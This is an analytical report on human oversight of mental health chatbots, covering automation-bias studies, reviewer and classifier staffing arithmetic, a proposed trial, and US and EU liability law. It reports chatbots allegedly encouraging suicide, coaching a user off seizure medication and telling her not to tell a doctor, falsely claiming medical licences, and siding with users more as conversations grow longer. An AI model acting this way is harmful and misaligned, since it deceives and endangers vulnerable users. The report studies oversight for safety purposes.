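*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers who used a fixed checklist. Ten licensed therapists audited notes from first appointments at Headway, a US network of mental health providers. They marked each note pass or fail on 13 items, such as whether it recorded any history of self-harm. From August 2025, the screen also showed a language model's verdict and its reasons.

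The average pass rate rose by only about two percentage points, but individual results moved by as much as 35 points in either direction. The large shifts occurred on items where auditors agreed with the model at least 90% of the time. Auditors passed more notes on self-harm history and on harm to others, and failed more on treatment planning.

There are two plausible explanations. The model may have found relevant sentences that auditors used to overlook, since a history of self-harm can appear anywhere in a long note. Or the auditors may have started to copy the model's verdicts. McLeod and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they compared two periods instead of randomly assigning auditors, and nobody had independently established the right answers. Any service that measures its software by how often reviewers agree with it has the same problem, since if reviewers defer to the software,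 its measured accuracy will rise even if the software hasn't improved.

Auditors also saved little time. An average review took 8.06 minutes with the model's help, compared with 8.77 minutes before.

### Error rates from other branches of medicine

The mental health studies don't measure how many harmful replies reviewers miss. The best evidence on error rates comes from other areas of medicine, where researchers can compare a clinician's decision with a known answer.

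*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
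|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Requiring reviewers to be licensed would therefore give only partial protection. The figures can't be applied directly to counsellors, because counsellors read words instead of images and few usable chatbots would be wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

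Other studies show that human review can help. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians may also be selective about drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used, 60% below the comparison rate of 0.69.

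These results are compatible with the mammogram study if the type of error matters. Speech-recognition mistakes often produce sentences that make no sense, so readers notice them, whereas a wrong suggestion about a mammogram looks just like a right one. *For the record* adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A counsellor would probably catch a draft that gives the wrong drug name, but might miss a fluent, kind reply that ignores the user's remark about being gone.

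Showing reviewers less can create a different problem. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of treatment decisions in acute respiratory failure, researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see inaccurate AI predictions and 134 to a version that withheld them. Withholding the predictions reduced the harm to accuracy overall, but it made clinicians more likely to leave patients who needed help untreated, apparently because they took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. This increase occurred only among clinicians who were new to AI. A supervisor who sees no alerts could make the same mistake.

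### Google's study of overseeing physicians

A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), tested human approval of an AI system's conclusions more directly. Its chatbot, g-AMIE, interviews patients by text but is not supposed to give them individual medical advice. After the interview, it writes a case note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. An experienced primary care physician then reads the transcript, edits the note and message, and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up.

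Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, none of which tested psychotherapy. The reviewing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits improved diagnostic quality in only four scenarios and reduced it in 13.

The same oversight was more useful when clinicians did the interview and wrote the draft. Editing improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios handled by early-career physicians and in about 17% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so reviewers had fewer faults to correct and more chances to make a diagnosis worse. If mental health chatbots improve, clinicians who edit their replies could eventually face the same problem.

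The physicians did catch some important errors. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented or misreported, and often added advice to seek more urgent care. The transcript was on the same screen as the note, which made facts easy to check. Review in this study was therefore better at correcting factual errors than errors of judgment.

Vedadi and colleagues caution that the raters and the overseeing physicians may have had different purposes. Some edits only shortened the notes, and a physician writing for billing would edit differently from one writing for a patient. The researchers were also testing their company's own system.

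Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. This saving depends on reviewing each case only once, at the end. A psychologist could approve a diagnosis or treatment plan that way. But no person checked g-AMIE's messages before patients read them, so this kind of review would not protect a user during therapy with a chatbot.

### How much reading a service would need

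The number of reviewers needed depends on how much they must read. In an invented example, a chatbot sends 200,000 messages a day and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each. Reading everything would take about 1,111 hours a day, or 139 people reading for eight hours without a break.

Now suppose that 1 message in 200 is dangerous, which makes 1,000 a day, and that a classifier flags 95% of the dangerous messages (its sensitivity) and 2% of the safe ones. It would catch 950 dangerous messages, miss 50, and raise 3,980 false alarms. Staff would have 4,930 messages to read, which would take about 27 hours, or a full day's work for three to four people.

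The result changes if danger is rarer, even when the classifier is just as good:

| | 1 message in 200 is dangerous | 1 message in 2,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages a day | 1,000 | 100 |
| Dangerous messages flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Dangerous messages missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 3,980 | 3,998 |
| Share of flags that are dangerous | 19% | 2% |
| Hours to read the flags | 27 | 23 |

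In the second case, a reviewer would read about 42 false alarms for each real danger. With a good chatbot, real dangers can be rare even among flagged messages, leaving reviewers with the kind of search that flagging is supposed to spare them.

Twenty seconds is also optimistic for a flagged message, because the reviewer may need to read the conversation that led up to it. At three minutes each, the 4,930 flags would take about 247 hours, or a full working day for 31 people. This is still less than a quarter of the time needed to read everything.

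So far, the example assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous message they read. Suppose instead that reviewers who read everything miss 20% of the dangerous messages because nearly all they see is harmless, while reviewers who read only flagged messages miss 5% of the dangerous ones they see. Reading everything would then let 200 dangerous messages through, while reading only flagged messages would let through about 98 (50 missed by the classifier and 48 by the reviewers). But if both groups missed 5%, reading everything would let through only 50. The better choice depends on how much reviewers' attention falls when they read everything, which the studies above didn't measure for chatbot replies.

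A service can also use flags to decide which replies to hold until a person has read them. In the first case above, this would delay 3,980 safe replies a day, compared with nearly 200,000 under full review. The 50 unsafe replies that the classifier missed would still go out immediately.

Finding those 50 takes a lot of staff time because they make up only about one in 3,900 of the 195,070 unflagged messages. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, staff would have to read a random sample of nearly 12,000, which takes about 65 hours. A service that samples a few hundred unflagged messages and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned very little about what its classifier misses.

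Grow Therapy's experience suggests that software can at least help reviewers find low-quality conversations. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, which covers about 350,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in others. The paper doesn't give the two rates. They could be 4% and 1%, or 80% and 20%, which would require very different staffing.

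Its reviewers also found faults that a counsellor approving drafts one by one might have missed, because each reply could seem acceptable on its own. The chatbot increasingly took the client's side in personal conflicts as a conversation went on. The company traced this to how much of the earlier conversation the model could see, and reduced that amount. The reviewers also found that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold.

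### Whether users do better with a person involved

Most of the evidence on human support comes from fixed digital programmes, especially CBT delivered over the internet. These programmes give everyone much the same lessons and exercises, which users complete either alone (unguided) or with a therapist or coach who messages or calls to answer questions and encourage them (guided).

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues combined the individual records of 9,751 people with depression from 39 trials. By the end of treatment, guided programmes had lowered depression by 0.8 points more than unguided ones on a 27-point scale. After six or twelve months, there was no clear difference. Guidance helped people with moderate or severe depression more than those with mild symptoms, who gained little from it.

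Schuster and colleagues cite more recent work finding that the difference between guided and unguided treatment is more complicated than researchers once thought, particularly over the long term and outside Western countries. They argue for keeping a therapist involved partly because a patient may feel a commitment to another person that software can't create. They accept that some motivated patients will improve without a therapist.

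Guidance on request might offer much of this benefit for less work. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier found no clinically relevant difference between guidance on request and regular guidance, which suggests that many users don't need a weekly message from a therapist. A chatbot service could save its clinicians' time for people who ask. However, people who turn to AI to avoid burdening anyone, as many did in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, may be slow to ask, and a user in serious danger may not ask at all. Guidance on request is therefore better suited to helping people through a treatment than to detecting a crisis.

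These findings may not carry over to generative chatbots, where human support could add either less or more. A human guide in a fixed programme explains confusing exercises and adapts examples to the user's life. A language model can already do this, so a person might add less. But a language model can also invent harmful advice, which a fixed programme can't do. Guides in trials of fixed programmes had no such errors to catch, so a person who notices them could add more to a chatbot than to an online course.

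Encouragement may also work differently with chatbots. In a fixed programme, a guide often encourages the user to finish all the lessons. A chatbot has no set endpoint, and some users already talk to it too much. A good supporter might encourage them to use it less and have more contact with friends. If a trial measured success by hours of use, this support would be counted as a failure.

The user must also believe that the supporter is human. At the Indian hotline, clients suspected they were talking to an AI in 1.5% of conversations where counsellors had no AI help, and the rate rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of the clients who voiced a suspicion, 21.5% said they wanted a human. If counsellors rely on polished AI drafts, clients could doubt that they are talking to a person and lose some of the benefit of human support.

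Review and support also compete for the same staff. In *To chat or bot to chat*, Coghlan, Leins and colleagues (2023) argue that chatbots need human supervision but warn that moderating them adds to workloads and may leave less time for face-to-face care. In the hour it takes to read 180 harmless messages, a therapist could phone six patients for ten minutes each. For a service whose users are mostly at low risk, the calls might do more good.

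### A trial that could settle the matter

Few studies test whether these chatbots work. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of interventions using language-model chatbots had been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. Even fewer studies compare levels of oversight. Therabot's participants all had the same close monitoring, and the Indian study had neither an AI-only group nor data on clients' recovery. Pham and colleagues note that research on people working with AI in general is divided, with some studies finding that the combination does worse than AI alone and others that it does better than either people or AI alone.

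A useful trial would randomly assign people to different levels of review while keeping the chatbot's model and instructions the same throughout. In one group, no person would routinely read the conversations. In a second, clinicians would read flagged conversations and step in when necessary. In a third, clinicians would approve every reply before it was sent. All three groups would keep the automatic crisis safeguards, because removing them for an experiment would be unethical.

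Half of each group would also receive a short weekly call from a supporter who didn't read the transcripts, to separate the effect of support from that of review. If users who got calls recovered faster at every level of review, the benefit would come from support. Review would explain a drop in harmful replies that occurred only where clinicians read the conversations.

The trial would have to measure harms as well as symptoms. Assessors who didn't know which group a conversation came from would look for harmful replies that reached users. The researchers would also record suicide attempts, hospital admissions, worsening symptoms and signs of dependence on the chatbot. They would need to ask users privately about suicidal thoughts, because people who know a clinician is reading may hide them. In the approval group, the software should save each original draft so that the researchers could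 count the dangerous drafts clinicians stopped or missed and the good ones they made worse.

Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose, as another invented example, that 1% of users suffer a serious harm without review and that review halves this rate. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 4,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than took part in the whole Therabot trial. A smaller trial could compare symptoms or harmful replies, which are more common, but would probably miss any difference in suicide attempts.

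A cheaper experiment could measure reviewers' errors first. Researchers could give counsellors a full shift of simulated conversations in which 1 draft in 200 is known to be dangerous, and vary the length of the shift and the effort needed to block a draft. This would resemble the mammogram experiment but with a realistic error rate, and no patient would receive the dangerous replies that counsellors missed.

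## Who is held responsible when a user is harmed

Reviewers and classifiers both miss some dangerous messages. When one gets through and a user is hurt, the blame could fall on the company that built the chatbot, the maker of its language model, the clinic that offered it, or the counsellor who was on shift. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about how learning machines affect responsibility. Courts have only recently begun to apply the law to chatbots and have decided very little.

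### Three arguments about blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. He started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions because it decides how the machine will behave. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while it works, until neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would be unjust, which leaves nobody to hold responsible.

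The best reply to Matthias's argument is that a developer can be responsible without foreseeing a chatbot's exact words, because it can foresee that a chatbot with millions of users will sometimes answer a suicidal person badly. Similarly, in many legal systems, the keeper of a tiger has to pay anyone it bites, even though the keeper couldn't know who that would be. Deborah Johnson, a scholar of computer ethics, argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people choose how to design such systems and who will answer for them. Matthias's argument also fits most current chatbots less well than the machines he had in mind, because the chatbots' language models generally stay the same between updates, so developers can test them in thousands of conversations before release.

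A developer that tested its chatbot carefully and warned users honestly about the risks may deserve little blame if a user still dies. But it could owe compensation, because the law sometimes requires payment without fault.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. In 2019 she described this person as a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes, although the design of the equipment had made those mistakes more likely.

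A counsellor who has 20 seconds to approve each draft could easily end up in this position. Elish objects to blame that exceeds a person's control, so her argument still allows for blaming a counsellor who ignores a clear threat of suicide and then points at the software. An investigator would therefore need to know whether the counsellor could see the earlier messages, had time to read them, and was free to reject the draft.

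Tom Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in 2024. Usually, software makes a recommendation and a clinician makes the final decision. Lawton and colleagues argue that this can reduce the clinician to a "sense check" while leaving them legally accountable for a recommendation they can't fully understand. They call clinicians in this position "liability sinks".

Clinicians often don't pay damages themselves. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, insurers cover many claims, and a defendant may be able to recover part of the money from the software's developer. These arrangements help less with a disciplinary hearing or the distress of having harmed a patient, and they protect self-employed clinicians less than hospital staff. Lawton and colleagues prefer designs that leave clinicians more room to reach decisions with their patients.

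Matthias's worry applies most directly to fully automatic chatbots, while the other two arise when a service adds a human reviewer. Hiring a reviewer to sign off on everything could appear to close the responsibility gap, but if that person can't realistically catch the errors, the company has only added someone to blame for them.

### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, an injured user, or the family of a user who has died, may be able to sue for malpractice, ordinary negligence or a defective product. They can bring more than one of these claims at once, and the rules vary by state.

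Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A patient who sues must show that the professional was treating them, fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and caused the harm. Other members of the profession usually testify about what that standard is. A counsellor who approves a chatbot's draft adopts it as their own message, so a court would probably judge it like anything else they told the patient.

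If a clinician supervises the service, a malpractice claim would concern the clinician's decisions outside the conversation itself, such as whether the chatbot suited the patient and how quickly to act on an alert. Expert witnesses might struggle to define competent supervision, because the profession has no settled practice on how many transcripts a supervisor should read. A fully automatic chatbot usually has no clinician to sue for malpractice.

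The defendant in an ordinary negligence claim can be a developer or a deployer, such as a clinic that chose an unsuitable product or left alerts unread all weekend. More oversight can help a defendant show that it took reasonable care, but it can also create duties. A service that tells users "our clinicians are watching" may have to monitor them with reasonable care, and users may rely on the promise instead of calling someone else. An unread alert is also damaging evidence because it shows that the service had the information but didn't use it.

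Causation is often the hardest part of a suicide case. The defendant may argue that the user's illness or decision was the real cause. A claimant has to show that a better reply or a timely phone call would probably have prevented the death, which is difficult when the person had been ill for years.

A product claim is about a defect in the chatbot itself and often needs no proof of carelessness. Courts commonly use one of two tests for a design defect. They consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they weigh the design's risks against its benefits, often in comparison with a safer design that was feasible. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law publication, the family in Raine v. OpenAI relies on the consumer-expectation argument.

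Oversight could help either side in a product liability case. A claimant could argue that escalation to a person was a safer design that the developer left out. If the product had a human reviewer, the developer could argue that the reviewer's mistake caused the harm. If a clinician prescribed the chatbot, the developer might also rely on a rule that many states apply to prescription drugs and devices, which lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the prescriber. The clinician would then be responsible for passing the warning on.

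All of this applies only if a chatbot counts as a product. If it is a service, the claimant normally has to prove carelessness, so the classification is one of the most important issues in the current lawsuits.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling so far concerns Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose death the American Psychological Association cited to federal regulators. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs Character.ai. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on the companies' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

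Character Technologies argued that strict product liability could not apply to its chatbot because it was software, not a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge rejected this argument and let the design claim continue. But she treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in its conversations.

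The distinction between an app's features and its expression is hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a feature. A sentence that encourages a user to die is expression, but it is also the output of a system that the company designed, trained and tested. A claimant would have a stronger case against the lack of a crisis procedure than against the wording of one reply.

The judge also allowed the claim that the companies owed users a duty of care. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the companies' free speech defence did not get the case dismissed.

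The part of the case about Google matters most for makers of language models. Garcia sued Google partly as a "component part manufacturer", a company that supplies a part of someone else's defective product. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's analysis on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge relied on allegations that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google had also licensed Character.ai's technology, hired its key engineers and provided its cloud computing. Google told Law360 that it was entirely separate from Character.ai and had not designed or managed any part of the app.

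Few model makers are so closely involved with a mental health chatbot. A start-up usually rents access to a model on standard terms and writes its own instructions for it. The model's maker could argue that it took no part in the integration and that its general-purpose model was not defective. The ruling doesn't settle whether this argument would succeed, because the judge accepted the claim on much stronger allegations.

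Garcia's case in Florida ended without a trial. It was one of five lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises that families settled in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). The others were in New York, Colorado and Texas. The families had alleged that the chatbots lacked clinical escalation procedures, reliable age checks and any way to notify parents when a child spoke of self-harm. The settlements didn't establish whether these allegations were true. They also meant that no appeal court would review the Florida ruling, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

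### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed information about suicide methods and encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help them show that a safer design was feasible.

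OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's argument that Raine broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice on self-harm. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he trusted had ignored him when he reached out to them. The company says the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. The full logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either account.

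OpenAI's argument about misuse has a weakness, because manufacturers are commonly expected to guard against misuse they can foresee. OpenAI's estimate of how many people share thoughts of suicide with ChatGPT each week suggests that such conversations are a regular part of its use. But the company published that estimate after Raine's death, so his parents would need other evidence of what it knew at the time. OpenAI's argument about his earlier illness is stronger because it bears directly on causation.

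The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine's case among many lawsuits over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. California's Judicial Council ordered courts to coordinate the lawsuits because they share questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families. One San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, now manages trial preparation for all of them. On 4 August 2026, he approved the team of lawyers leading the claimants' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

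*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, reports 33 coordinated cases. It says that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would take it outside product liability law, while the families call design choices such as prioritising emotional intimacy over safety product defects. One of the newest claimants is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the family and the boy's conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy.

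Habib's suit reportedly faults ChatGPT for neither ending the conversation nor alerting emergency services when his son spoke of suicide. These would be very different duties. Software can end a conversation by itself, although this may leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to. To alert emergency services, the company must know where the user is and decide when the danger justifies breaching their privacy. A ruling that developers must alert emergency services would push general-purpose chatbots towards some form of escalation to people, even though no clinic is involved.

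OpenAI has also argued that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made this argument to a federal court in California on 18 November 2026, in cases about a mass shooting in Canada. If courts accept that ChatGPT is neither a product nor a therapist, the families suing would have to rely mainly on ordinary negligence and consumer protection law. They would then need to prove what careful developers do, in an industry with few agreed standards.

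In another federal ruling, on 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg continue its suit against OpenAI. Soelberg killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI wanted the suit dismissed because his mother's estate had sued separately in a state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge considered the two cases different enough for both to continue. The ruling was procedural, so he did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

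In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a day-by-day schedule for stopping her anti-seizure medicine and told her not to mention it to a doctor. They claim this was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court when IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The company called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

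In the other suit, filed in November, the parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that Google's Gemini chatbot helped her plan her suicide on a school-issued laptop. She did not attempt suicide. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* quotes the family's lawyers as saying Gemini never alerted her parents or the school. Google replied that it shows hotline information to people who may be in crisis. The claims described are against Google, which made both the chatbot and the model. As the deployer, a school in this position might say that it supplied a laptop for lessons and never offered a mental health service, though a claimant could reply that it controlled which tools pupils could open.

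On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A consumer law claim can suit a government better than the kind of claim a family brings, because it concerns what the company told the public and may not require proof that the chatbot caused a particular death.

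### Pennsylvania and the chatbot called Emilie

In May 2026, Pennsylvania treated a chatbot's false credentials as a licensing offence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) accuses Character Technologies of the unlawful practice of medicine. A state investigator searched Character.ai for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

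The state alleges that Emilie claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and to be licensed in both Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by 17 April. The investigator was not a patient and suffered no harm, but under the state's Medical Practice Act, the medical board can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was injured. The law firm Dechert says the state wants a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

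Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Character.ai declined to discuss the case. The company did say that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries a disclaimer telling people not to rely on them for professional advice. It might argue that whoever invented Emilie is responsible for her, but that person probably didn't write the licence number, which the company's model produced during the conversation. The disclaimer could also matter, though it has less force when the character contradicts it in answer to a direct question.

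*AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI was still pending in August, and public reports up to 4 December show no decision. Holland & Knight call it the first action by a state medical board alleging that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation. Jordan Cohen, a health lawyer not involved in the case, says in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* that other states could bring similar claims if Pennsylvania wins. A win would stop the conduct, but it wouldn't compensate a user or establish what a supervised chatbot may do.

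### What courts have decided about human oversight

As of 4 December 2026, no published ruling appears to have decided how human oversight changes liability for a mental health chatbot. People used the products in these lawsuits without a clinician involved, so judges have had no reason to consider whether a reviewer's approval protects a developer or how many conversations a supervisor must read. The claims most relevant to oversight were that chatbots lacked escalation procedures, but the families settled before any court could rule on them.

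For now, companies have to rely on lawyers' predictions. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises telehealth companies, warns that human review may offer little legal protection if it is nominal, delayed or unable to change the software's recommendation. That seems right for negligence claims, since a defendant can hardly prove reasonable care by pointing to a reviewer who had no chance of preventing the harm. It is less certain for product liability claims, where the software's design may matter more than how careful the reviewer was.

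Utah's clinical pilots show that a regulator can require oversight without promising protection from lawsuits. In one pilot, Nolla Health's software prescribes acne treatments, and physicians review every prescription at first. The company may reduce this review in stages to a sample of at least 10% if physicians agree with the software 95% of the time and the software misses no case it should have stopped. The agreements suspend only certain licensing rules. According to Holland & Knight, they don't shield anyone from malpractice claims or change the standard of care, so a patient harmed by the software in the last phase could still sue, and might question why no physician had reviewed the prescription.

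A separate Utah agreement lets a chatbot from the company Legion Health authorise refills of psychiatric medicines. That is closer to mental health care, but renewing a prescription is a much narrower task than providing therapy.

### The European rules

Much of the American argument over whether chatbots are products or services will soon matter less in the European Union. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that users reach over the internet. It will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. National laws based on the 1985 directive will continue to govern older products, but a substantial modification after the December date may bring an existing chatbot under the new rules.

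An injured user has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but does not have to prove carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health but not ordinary upset, so a user whose chatbot conversations led to a diagnosed illness could claim without a physical injury.

The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect the software. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is so technical that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving the defect, the causal link or both, the court can presume them, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These provisions could matter more than the rule on fault to a family trying to explain why a language model produced a particular sentence.

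The user can claim against the manufacturer of the whole product and, in many cases, the manufacturer of a defective component, which can include a language model. The European rule therefore applies to the model's maker more directly than the Florida ruling did, although the claimant must still show that the model itself was defective and caused the harm. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative may be liable. A clinic that only offers the chatbot usually isn't liable under the directive, but it could be if it substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control. It can also face a negligence claim under national law.

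One provision concerns clinicians who might become liability sinks. The manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a defect and another person's mistake together cause the damage. A developer whose chatbot drafted a dangerous reply couldn't halve the user's compensation because a counsellor had approved it, though it could later try to recover part of the money from the counsellor's employer. The victim's own fault, however, can reduce the compensation. Terms of service can't exclude the manufacturer's liability.

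The directive does not treat information as a product, but the boundary between information and software remains uncertain. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice told readers to leave a horseradish treatment for pain on for hours instead of minutes. A developer that sends only approved content could argue that a bad paragraph in its library is information, like the newspaper column. But if its software sends a good paragraph to the wrong person, the fault is in the matching, which is much easier to describe as a software defect. The Florida judge's distinction between an app and the expressions in it raises a similar problem.

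The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each output. The degree of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, which leaves room for either reviewing outputs before they are sent or monitoring them afterwards.

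A mental health chatbot that uses AI is generally high-risk if it is a medical device that needs review by an outside body, which means Class IIa or above for the products described by Marsfeldt and colleagues. A general wellbeing app would often not be subject to the duty. The National Law Review reports that an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. That law postponed the high-risk rules, including this duty, to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

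Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the oversight duty applies, a user could argue that a chatbot was defective because its clinicians had no way to stop it. Until then, the user would have to show in some other way that the design was unsafe. The EU has no fault-based liability law specifically for AI, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025.

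### The worked message again

The user in the earlier example wrote, "I stopped my medication last week and I feel fine. Nobody would notice if I were gone." Suppose the chatbot replies badly and the user is seriously hurt that night. The closest real lawsuit is the Wan case, but it involves much more direct advice. In this example, the chatbot only missed a warning sign, and the user never named the medication.

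If a user is harmed after an approved-content chatbot sends them a gratitude exercise, the clinicians who checked the exercise can easily defend themselves because there was nothing wrong with it. The developer had the best chance of preventing the harm because it chose the rule for selecting content and decided what the crisis classifier would look for.

When a counsellor reviews each chatbot reply before it is sent, the counsellor is the last person who can stop a harmful one. If a reply harmed a user, the user's lawyer would probably begin with the counsellor and the employer, because a named person approved the message. But if records showed that the counsellor had approved 900 drafts that shift and could see only the latest exchange, the employer's decisions would look at least as careless as the counsellor's, and the developer would have to explain why its screen hid the earlier messages.

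In a supervised service, responsibility would depend largely on whether the software raised an alert. If it did and nobody responded for ten hours, the deployer and the clinician on duty would have difficulty defending the delay. If it didn't, attention would turn to the developer's classifier and to whoever decided that clinicians needn't read unflagged conversations. The clinician who accepted the patient might also have to explain why someone taking that medicine was suitable for the service.

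When a chatbot is fully automatic, the developer is the main defendant, and the user may have no deployer or clinician to hold responsible. If the developer rents its model from another company, the developer may blame the model, while that company blames the developer's instructions. The user would want to sue both companies and obtain records of what each had tested.

The table sets out the likely positions, which are inferences from general legal principles and will vary between countries and US states. In each case, the user or their family would still have to prove that a better response would have prevented the harm.

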